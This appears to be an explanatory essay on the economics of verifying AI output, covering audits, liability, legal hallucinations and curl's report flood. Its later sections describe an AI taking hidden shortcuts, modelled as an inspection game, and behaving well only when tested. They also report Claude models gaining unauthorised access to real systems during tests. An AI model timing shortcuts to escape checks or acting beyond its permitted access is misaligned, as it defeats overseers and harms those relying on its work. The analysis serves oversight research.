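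It took about 100 false images to measure an officer's performance with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By their formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390. An employer who plants errors in 5% of AI answers would need each worker to check about 7,700 answers to reach 0.9. A decision to retrain or dismiss someone requires scores this reliable, but a bonus for each catch doesn't, because luck evens out over time.

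Making the images realistic has been difficult. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had officers rate 600 false images and found that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation. The share was 8% for threats in bags and 65% for threats among loose items in trays. Some weapons seemed to float at odd angles or pass through the heel of a shoe. The less realistic images also tended to show the threat from an angle that made it easier to recognise, so they may have overstated officers' skill at detecting threats.

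Planted errors might also help people find real ones by making errors less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from mixing planted targets into a search. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting extra targets did no more to help people find targets than having two people check each image.

### Choosing what to pay for

The table compares the ways of paying for a check that costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. It also includes one more option, a reward for each real AI error the worker corrects.

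| What the employer pays for | Payment at 1% / 0.1% error rate | Average pay per answer at 1% / 0.1% | What the employer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort it can see | $1 / $1 | $1 / $1 | Whether each check was genuine |
| Each correct answer | $125 / $1,250 | $125 / $1,250 | Whether answers are right, and the error rate |
| A batch of 100 with no errors | $221 / $1,326 | $1.81 / $13 | Whether every answer is right, and the error rate |
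| Each real error caught | $125 / $1,250 | $1 / $1 | Whether corrections are right, and the error rate |
| Each planted error caught (5% planted) | $25 / $25 | $1 / $1 | Where it planted the errors |

Paying for effort is simplest when the employer can see it, as when two people review a contract together. If the employer can't see the effort, rewarding people for catching errors costs far less than rewarding them for correct answers.

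Paying workers a bonus for catching real errors avoids the work of planting fake ones, and its average cost doesn't rise as the AI improves. But at an error rate of 0.1%, someone who checks 1,000 answers has a 45% chance of earning no bonus. The employer also has to set the bonus from an estimate of the error rate. If the AI is better than the employer thinks, the bonus will be too small, and a worker who realises this will stop checking. If errors are planted in 5% of answers, the worker earns a bonus about once in 25 answers, and the employer knows the planted error rate because it chose that rate.

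That advantage also creates a risk, because planted errors can keep people checking after checking stops being worthwhile. At $1.05 per real answer, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth paying for only if each real error caught saves more than about $132 when the AI's error rate is 1%, or more than about $1,320 when it is 0.1%. Catching planted errors doesn't count towards those savings, so the employer still has to estimate the AI's real error rate to decide when to stop.

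## When someone else pays for the error

An employer who bears the loss from an error can pay people to look for it. But the loss often falls on someone who has no say in whether anyone checks, such as a client, a patient or a judge.

In the running example, a perfect check and a repair take 10 minutes each and a wrong answer loses 600 minutes. Suppose only 100 of those minutes fall on the person who uses the answer. Their own break-even error rate is 10/(100 − 10), or 11%, while the rate for everyone together is still 10/590, or 1.7%. If the error rate is between the two, a sensible person who counts only their own time will skip a check that is worthwhile overall.

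| Error rate | User's cost, unchecked (minutes) | Everyone's cost, unchecked | Cost with a check (all paid by the user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 30.0 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 60.0 | 11.0 |
| 15% | 15.0 | 90.0 | 11.5 |

At an error rate of 10%, skipping the check saves the user one minute but loses 49 minutes for everyone combined. The user would check at 15%, so when the AI improves from 15% to 10%, the user stops checking and the total loss rises from 11.5 minutes to 60. This can't happen when a well-informed user bears the whole loss.

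The search model gives a similar result. If finding an error takes five minutes on average and the AI errs on 10% of answers, this user checks for 2.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and misses errors in 5.6% of answers instead of 0.85%. Someone who bore the whole loss but believed the AI erred 6.6 times less often than it does would check for the same time. An observer who sees only the short checks can't tell whether the user trusts the AI too much or doesn't bear the whole loss, but the remedies differ. Telling people the true error rate helps if they trust the AI too much, but does nothing if they already know the rate and don't bear the whole loss.

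Penalizing the user by the other 500 minutes for each escaped error would close the gap. If only one escaped error in five is traced to the user, the penalty for each traced error has to be 2,500 minutes.

### Workers and the institutions they work for

Huang and colleagues study how a worker's incentives differ from an institution's. The worker decides whether to give a job to the AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the job by hand. The worker weighs the chance of a right answer against their own effort, while the institution gains and loses more from the outcome and gives only partial weight to the worker's effort.

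The worker's best choice always falls into one of three regimes:

- Own work, for people who are quick at the job and poor at checking.
- Unchecked delegation, for people who are slow at the job and poor at checking.
- Checked delegation, for people who are good enough at checking.

In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A right answer is worth 14 units more than a wrong one to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, which gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker does. Relative to effort, getting the answer right therefore matters about six times as much to the institution as to the worker. The table applies their formulas to a worker who spends 1.2 units of effort doing the job by hand and would spend 1 unit on the fullest possible check.

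| AI is right | AI errors the worker could find at full effort | Worker's best choice | AI errors actually found | Final answers right | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20% | own work | – | 75% | 7.14 |
| 70% | 20% | unchecked delegation | 0% | 70% | 6.20 |
| 65% | 35% | own work | – | 75% | 7.14 |
| 65% | 36% | checked delegation | 26% | 72% | 6.46 |
| 65% | 50% | checked delegation | 45% | 77% | 7.64 |
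| 70% | 50% | checked delegation | 40% | 79% | 8.30 |

The first two rows show that a better AI can lower the value of someone's work. When the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker stops doing the job and passes on whatever the AI produces. The institution is worse off than it was without AI until the AI's accuracy reaches about 74%.

The next two rows show the same effect for a slightly better checker. A worker who could find 35% of the AI's errors does the job by hand, while one who could find 36% delegates it and partially checks the result. At the point where the worker switches, they value the effort saved as much as the accuracy lost. The institution gives accuracy far more weight, so it loses almost a tenth of the value of the work.

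People who check well are worth more with AI, and even more with a better AI. This can also change who meets the institution's standard. Someone who needs 4 units of effort to do the job by hand is worth 6.3 units without AI, but 6.9 with the 65% AI if they can find half of its errors. If the institution requires 6.4, this worker now qualifies, and the fast worker in the second row no longer does.

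None of these workers is lazy or misinformed. If they weighed right answers against effort as the institution does, AI could never lower the value of their work. Trusting AI too much makes the problem worse because more people then delegate without enough checking.

The sudden switches to delegation are less certain than the losses in workers' value. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises increasingly fast as workers delegate more, workers delegate part of the work and switch gradually, but some still become less valuable.

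### The radiology illustration

Huang and colleagues also applied the model to data from the clinician described earlier, who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. Given the stakes they infer, the model predicts that this clinician would do better reading the cases alone than using the AI.

By their estimates and formulas, if an upgrade raised the AI's accuracy from 36.8% to just over 41%, the clinician would switch from reading each case in 173 seconds to glancing at the AI's answer for about 36 seconds. The accuracy of the final readings would fall from 44.7% to about 42%, and the value of the work to the hospital would fall from 134 units to about 65. That value would return to 134 only when the AI's accuracy reached about 43%, by which point the clinician would not be checking at all.

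This example illustrates the model but doesn't test it. It rests on one clinician, and Huang and colleagues chose the hospital's stakes themselves. They don't claim to have measured any effect of AI on the clinician's work.

### The price of a consultant's wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) measured both the time AI saved and the errors it added. In the experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. About half had to choose which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, a task the researchers designed so that the AI would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer.

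| | Right answers | Average time (minutes) | Loss per wrong answer at which AI stops saving time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 | 49 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 | 47 |

Lijo calculated the last column by dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors. For the third group, that is 11.5/0.245, so using AI on this task saved time overall only if someone could undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. Counting only the margin of error in the accuracy figures, that limit could be anywhere from 33 to 83 minutes, but a company that has invested in the wrong brand would need much longer than 83 minutes to undo the mistake.

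Using GPT-4 with the overview can save the consultant time even when it loses time overall. Suppose a wrong recommendation wastes 600 minutes in total, 30 of them the consultant's. The consultant then saves about 4 minutes per task on average, while everyone together, including the consultant, loses about 135.

The client may also find it harder to notice the mistake. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive. Even wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than wrong ones written without it.

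These figures don't describe consulting in general. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that GPT-4 helped consultants work faster and better on 18 other tasks. A current model might also solve the brand task.

### Who should be liable

The law can make someone who could have prevented a loss pay for it. With AI, that could be the operator, who can check the answer, or the developer, who can make the AI more accurate. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, models what each does under different liability rules.

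In their numerical example, an operator chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one, such as building to a new design, worth 4. The risky option has a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm to other people and 4 to the operator's reputation. The AI advises for or against it. The AI's output is either reliable, and therefore right, or a hallucination, which is no more accurate than a coin toss. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but buyers can't see how much it has spent.

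The table gives the results of their formulas for this example, converted into error rates.

| Who pays for harm to others | Operator checks favourable advice if the AI's error rate is | Does the developer have a reason to improve the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | between 5.3% and 43% | No |
| Developer | (never checks) | Yes |
| Developer if the operator checked, otherwise the operator | above 2.3% | Only if the operator will check |

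When operators are liable, they bear the whole loss, so they check exactly as much as is worthwhile for everyone. But the developer doesn't improve the AI, because buyers who can't see an improvement won't pay for it. When the developer is liable, it improves the AI, but operators follow favourable advice without checking, and the threat to their reputation is too small to stop them.

Which liability rule is better depends on the AI's error rate before the developer invests in improving it, so the best rule may change as AI advances. In the example, making operators liable produces more total value when that rate is above about 17%. Below that, further improvement matters more than checking, so making the developer liable is better.

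The third rule leads to too much checking. If operators have to prove only that they checked, not what they found, they may also discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway, because the developer will pay.

Making developers liable can also reduce adoption. If the AI's error rate starts between 38% and 43%, operators who are liable would still use it and check its answers. If the developer were liable instead, operators would use the AI without checking, and the developer would owe more in damages than it could charge, so it would not sell the AI.

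De Chiara and colleagues give another reason why adoption could fall when the developer is liable. Operators who worry about their reputation might avoid the AI because they know they won't bother to check it. The paper's formulas don't seem to support this. At the same price and accuracy, removing operators' liability can't make any way of using the AI worse for them, so anyone who would use it when liable would also use it when not liable.

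The conflict between the two rules disappears if buyers can see how accurate the AI is. They will then pay more for a more accurate one, so the developer has a reason to improve it even when operators are liable. Trustworthy public tests could therefore partly replace developer liability. Operator liability also works only if operators can pay for the harm they cause, and many people who use AI could not.

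### Invented cases in court

When someone files a document that cites court cases an AI invented, the other side's lawyers and the judge may spend hours looking for them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It contained 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

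The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

The database can't include errors that no court noticed, and errors may be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that said in February the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements of law. A reader can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't say what the filing claims.

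Courts can make the person who didn't check pay some of the cost of the error. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the same appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with several invented citations and for evasive answers about them. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. But penalties are inconsistent. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wrote that the errors had made the court's work harder and called for sanctions.

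Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300. By the break-even rule, if courts punish every false citation, a $2,500 fine makes the check worthwhile for the lawyer when more than 12% of briefs contain one. A $10,000 penalty lowers that break-even rate to 3%. If courts punish only half of the false citations, the rates double to 24% and 6%. The risk to a lawyer's reputation lowers the rates, but people representing themselves have no professional reputation to lose.

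Faster checks can encourage verification as much as heavier fines can. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project that compare AI's legal work with real court records. If such a tool cut the time for a check from an hour to five minutes, checking would be worthwhile at error rates above 1%, even with the $2,500 fine.

### Security reports that somebody else has to check

Volunteers who maintain free software face a similar problem. Daniel Stenberg, the longtime maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. He and a small team have to judge every report of a possible security flaw.

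The project used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for each real flaw. With AI, people could produce a convincing report in minutes and leave the checking to the team. According to the technology news site LWN, Stenberg estimated that the share of real reports had dropped from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. So the team had to read about three to five times as many reports to find one flaw. For someone sending unchecked reports, even a 1 in 25 chance of the smallest reward was worth $20 per report, and a false report cost the sender nothing.

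The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the project returned to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, in March, and how the junk reports stopped being a problem. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI was also improving at the time.

The team's workload didn't fall, because good reports arrived even faster than bad ones had. By May, the team was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever.

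Judging good reports takes time too. In one batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg and the team confirmed five security flaws and 36 ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong and proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. In June, a list of 22 issues from an outside engineer, probably found with OpenAI's models, yielded one confirmed flaw. By then, Stenberg had 18 confirmed flaws waiting for publication.

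These reports make curl safer, so the senders are no longer just leaving others to deal with their mistakes. But the senders still decide how many reports to submit, while others spend the time judging them. A fine for wrong reports would do little to change this, because most of the reports are now useful.

### What one person's check could teach others

Someone who checks an AI's answers learns things about the AI that could also help everyone else who uses it for similar work. A person who considers only their own future use of the AI will therefore check too little, even if they bear the full loss from every error.

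In the earlier example of a new tool, each early check loses about 8 minutes on average. Someone who will use the tool for only ten answers shouldn't check any of them, because they have too few left to benefit from what they learn. But if 20 such people check 20 of their combined 200 answers and share the results, they save about 740 minutes in total. Unless they agree to share the work, each of them does best to wait for the others to check.

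Proving that an AI no longer needs checking is even more wasteful to do alone. In Lijo's search model, the proof takes 352 audits without an error. At 10 minutes per audit, that is about 59 hours for one person, or about 35 minutes each for 100 people who split the audits.

People who check an AI's answers have little reason to publish the results. Recording them takes time, the answers may be confidential, and a firm that knows where an AI fails has an advantage over competitors that don't. Charlotin's database is an exception, but it includes only errors that reached a court decision. It therefore can't show how often AI gets citations wrong. Legal databases are another exception. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that they have begun to mark invented authorities in the documents they hold, so later readers don't have to search for the same missing case.

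Like a person's own audits, shared results apply only to similar work done with the same version of the AI.

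## Checking systems more capable than their checkers

The models so far assume that a person who spends enough time can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When an AI system is more capable than its overseers, that gets harder, and three numbers in the break-even rule change. The error rate, q, falls. The checking cost, k, rises because fewer people can judge the work and each needs more time. The loss from an error, L, grows because people trust better systems with more important jobs.

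A perfect check saves q(L − R) on average. When the repair R is small compared with the loss L, this is close to qL, so the value of checking falls only if the error rate q falls by a larger factor than the loss rises. In the table, a repair takes 10 minutes.

| Change | Error rate | Loss (minutes) | Cost of a check (minutes) | Saved by a check (minutes) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
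| Starting point | 5% | 600 | 10 | 29.5 | Yes |
| Errors fall tenfold, loss doubles | 0.5% | 1,200 | 10 | 6.0 | No |
| Errors fall tenfold, loss rises a hundredfold | 0.5% | 60,000 | 10 | 300 | Yes |
| The same, and checks get 40 times slower | 0.5% | 60,000 | 400 | 300 | No |

People stop checking in both the second and the last row, but they are safer than before only in the second. In the last row, they stop because checking takes too long to be worthwhile, and an unchecked answer loses 300 minutes on average, ten times as much as at the start. Using the answer then makes sense only if it is worth more than 300 minutes. Redoing the job by hand may no longer be possible.

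The search model leads to a similar problem. Suppose finding an error takes ten times as long as in Lijo's example and missing it does ten times as much harm. At an error rate of 5%, a well-informed person would check for about 90 minutes instead of nine. The share of answers with a missed error would stay at about 0.8%, but each missed error would now waste 6,000 minutes.

### Cheap work and scarce checking

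Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on the gap between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long a mistake takes to show. They sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
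|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

People first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, Catalini and colleagues expect more work to move into the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms will use much of this work unchecked, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the losses. Measured output then grows faster than useful output, and hidden errors build up. Catalini, interviewed by Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, compares these errors to a debt that will eventually come due.

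The supply of good checkers may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking over much of that work. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces people's work instead of supporting it.

Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a tempting shortcut, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. In the tests of AI reviewers described earlier, models did share blind spots, but a second model still caught some errors that the first had missed.

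Other economists disagree about where the bottleneck will be. In a model by Pascual Restrepo that Catalini and colleagues discuss, AI eventually does every task that growth depends on. If checking is one of those tasks, the shortage of human checkers is temporary. Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller gains from AI, partly because tasks with no objective measure of success are hard to automate. If he is right, AI will do poorly at many of the tasks that are hardest to check, and the Runaway Risk Zone will be smaller than Catalini and colleagues predict.

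The theory also depends on verification staying expensive. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for observing agents could lower its cost, so the predicted gap between the two costs could close. Leaving work unchecked isn't necessarily a mistake, because some checks cost more than they save.

### When submissions outgrow reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a narrower argument about institutions that have to review whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The reviewers' workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If the workload grows by a fixed percentage every year and the number of reviewers doesn't grow, the workload exceeds their capacity after

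ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years

where g is the yearly growth rate and s is today's capacity divided by today's workload. An office with twice the capacity it needs, and a workload growing by 30% a year, runs out in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff buys another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would make the original capacity last 5.0 years. Hiring the same number of extra reviewers every year delays the problem further but doesn't prevent it, because compound growth eventually overtakes steady growth.

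Some offices have already seen such surges. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less, approve more and grant patents less likely to be valid.

One objection is that a more accurate AI makes review easier. Naito replies that the number of failures can still rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. For example, 1,000 filings with a 5% error rate include 50 bad ones, while 10,000 with a 1% error rate include 100. But the second batch also includes 9,900 good filings instead of 950, so whether the change is harmful depends on how much a good filing is worth and how much damage a bad one does. Naito's argument is strongest where a single failure can be catastrophic.

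Another objection is that AI can do the reviewing. Naito correctly answers that someone then has to verify the AI reviewer, but that person doesn't have to repeat every review. An institution can estimate how many errors the AI reviewer misses by planting known errors or rechecking a random sample, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of submissions. This works for common errors, but much less well for very rare ones.

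The disagreement is about whether AI speeds up reviewers once or keeps speeding them up. Naito assumes a limited gain. If reviewing capacity also grew by a fixed percentage every year, the workload would overtake it only by growing faster. Naito hasn't fitted the model to any real institution, and the model excludes work whose volume is controlled, such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's own staff.

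When reviewers are already overloaded, they should do the most valuable reviews first, as they would under a deadline. Naito instead proposes limiting what reaches them, by scoring submissions on features such as length and number of claims and making those above a cap wait. In simulations with assumed numbers, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers.

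### Why the remaining errors may be harder to find

Every calculation so far treats errors as accidents that happen at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone is checking. There are two reasons to doubt this for a very capable AI.

Developers train AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, which removes the errors that graders notice and leaves the others. In *Aligned to whom?*, the software engineer Lopopolo (2026) argues that models picked up some bad programming habits because non-experts rewarded those habits during training, and that automated graders have the same weakness.

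Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 obvious errors, of which a checker finds 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which it finds 20%. If training removes the errors the checker finds, five obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain. The error rate falls from 10% to 4.5%, but the same checker, with the same effort, now finds only 28% of the errors instead of 55%. Anyone still using the old detection rate would think their checks catch about twice the share of errors that they do.

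The second reason is that an AI might behave differently depending on how likely it is to be caught. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides how often to inspect and the inspected party decides how often to break the rules.

### An inspection game

Suppose an AI can do a task properly or take a hidden shortcut. It gains 1 point if nobody catches the shortcut and loses 4 points if someone does, where points measure whatever its training has led it to pursue. The overseer spends 10 minutes on a perfect check and 10 minutes on a repair, and loses 600 minutes if a shortcut goes uncaught.

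| | Overseer checks | Overseer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| AI works properly | Overseer loses 10 minutes; AI gets 0 | Overseer loses 0; AI gets 0 |
| AI takes the shortcut | Overseer loses 20 minutes; AI loses 4 points | Overseer loses 600 minutes; AI gains 1 point |

If the overseer never checks, the AI does best by always taking the shortcut, so the overseer should always check. But then the AI never takes the shortcut, and the checks waste time. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both to choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing.

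1. Let the overseer check a share a of the answers. The AI gains nothing on average from a shortcut when (1 − a) × 1 = a × 4, so a is 20%.
2. Let the AI take the shortcut in a share v of the answers. The overseer gains nothing on average from a check when v(600 − 10) = 10, so v is 1.7%.

The second result is that the AI takes shortcuts at the break-even error rate, k/(L − R), which is just often enough to make checking worthwhile. If greater capability makes the AI's work take ten times as long to check, the shortcut rate rises to 17%.

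Heavier penalties don't reduce shortcuts in this game. If the AI loses 9 points instead of 4 when caught, the overseer checks only 10% of the answers and the shortcut rate stays at 1.7%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments in which inspectors did inspect less when punishments were heavier, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts.

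An overseer can do much better by committing to a checking rate in advance and telling the AI what it is. If the overseer always checks slightly more than 20% of answers, the AI never benefits from taking a shortcut. The overseer then loses about 2 minutes per answer to checking, compared with an average loss of 10.2 minutes in the equilibrium. But these checks find nothing, so an overseer who applied the break-even rule to each answer would stop making them, and the AI would start taking shortcuts again.

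With these numbers, the check also has to detect at least 20% of shortcuts. Below that rate, the AI can expect to gain from taking shortcuts even if every answer is checked.

### Does the game fit an AI system?

The game applies only if the AI's behaviour depends on the chance of getting caught. An AI that misreads a figure in a table would do so however often someone checks, so the original break-even rule is the right model for ordinary mistakes like this.

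AI agents can act strategically when an experiment gives them a reason to. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), language-model agents sought approval for proposals that an auditor might check. The threat of a targeted audit greatly limited false claims, so nobody had to verify everything. A stronger temptation to mislead didn't always lead to more failed audits, because an agent could make narrower claims that were harder to fault. The experiment set up these incentives on purpose, so it doesn't show how often AI systems act strategically in ordinary work.

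The game also assumes that the AI can't tell which answers the overseer will check. An AI that recognises a test can work properly during it and take shortcuts elsewhere. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models this situation and shows that more tests don't always raise the chance of catching a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers.

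Repeating an audit normally raises the chance of catching a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the faults in those. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. This assumes the fault is still there when the auditor looks. If a system misbehaves only when it isn't being inspected, repeating the audit doesn't make the misbehavior more likely to be caught.

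Unlike a tax inspector, a developer can change what the other player wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a more cooperative arrangement, in which the AI chooses whether to act or ask and the human chooses whether to oversee. Oversight takes much less effort when the AI asks at the right moments. But the arrangement relies on the AI submitting to oversight voluntarily, so it can't by itself protect against an AI that doesn't.

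### Rare and catastrophic failures

A good record on everyday errors is weak evidence about rare, deliberate or catastrophic failures, because these may have different causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such failures can be to find. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

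Anthropic found three of the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had roughly a one in 120,000 chance of including any of them. But the average is misleading. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so searching where the conditions were unusual was far more useful than sampling at random. The search needed AI because no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, but the first AI search missed one of the four incidents.

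*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure without relying on samples. They want to estimate it from the structure a model learns in training, even if nobody has ever seen the model fail that way. This is still a research goal, and overseers cannot use it yet.

People who work on AI risk disagree about how much of the danger comes from rare failures. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks misalignment could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe even if AI systems did what people intended on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk probably comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. If RohanS is right, even an excellent record on ordinary tasks would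 be weak evidence of safety.

Developers have to judge these risks anyway. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

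In the break-even rule, limited capability keeps the loss, L, small but doesn't show that the probability of misbehaviour, q, is small. A judgement that rests on limited capability therefore has to be made again for each more capable model, even one that makes fewer mistakes on every ordinary test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

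AI systems may soon be more capable than their checkers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

### Answers that come with a proof

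Greater capability doesn't always make checking harder. For example, an AI can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a fairly small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. An ordinary computer can run this check even if finding the proof took exceptional ability. The check requires no insight into the proof and doesn't depend on the AI's honesty or skill.

AI systems used this method for several major results in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an important problem in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November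 2026) reports that this proof also has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

The same approach works for some software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take too much labor for most software. For example, verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

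If starting the proof checker takes six seconds of a person's time and an error would waste 600 minutes, the break-even error rate is about one in 5,900. It therefore makes sense to check every proof, which leaves the AI no unchecked answers where it could take a shortcut. This is why Naito's argument about overloaded reviewers excludes work that a machine can check. Such work is also the clearest exception to Catalini and colleagues' forecast that checking will stay expensive.

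The checker still has to confirm that the AI proved the right statement. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the AI proves that the program's output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that condition. The statement also has to include the condition that the output contains the same items as the input. Lean can't detect the missing condition, because the proof of the weaker statement is correct.

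Software proofs can be narrow in a similar way. Some of the new proofs Anthropic describes show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than passing a few tests, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the library computes the right results.

Reading the statement is an ordinary check, with its own error rate, cost and loss. This is relatively easy for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians agreed on the statement long before anyone found a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean version matches it. For a new payroll system, someone has to write down everything the program should and shouldn't do, including in cases that haven't come up yet. Settling the statement before the AI starts work prevents the AI from making its job easier by choosing a weaker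 one. For a hiring decision or a business strategy, nobody knows how to write such a statement.
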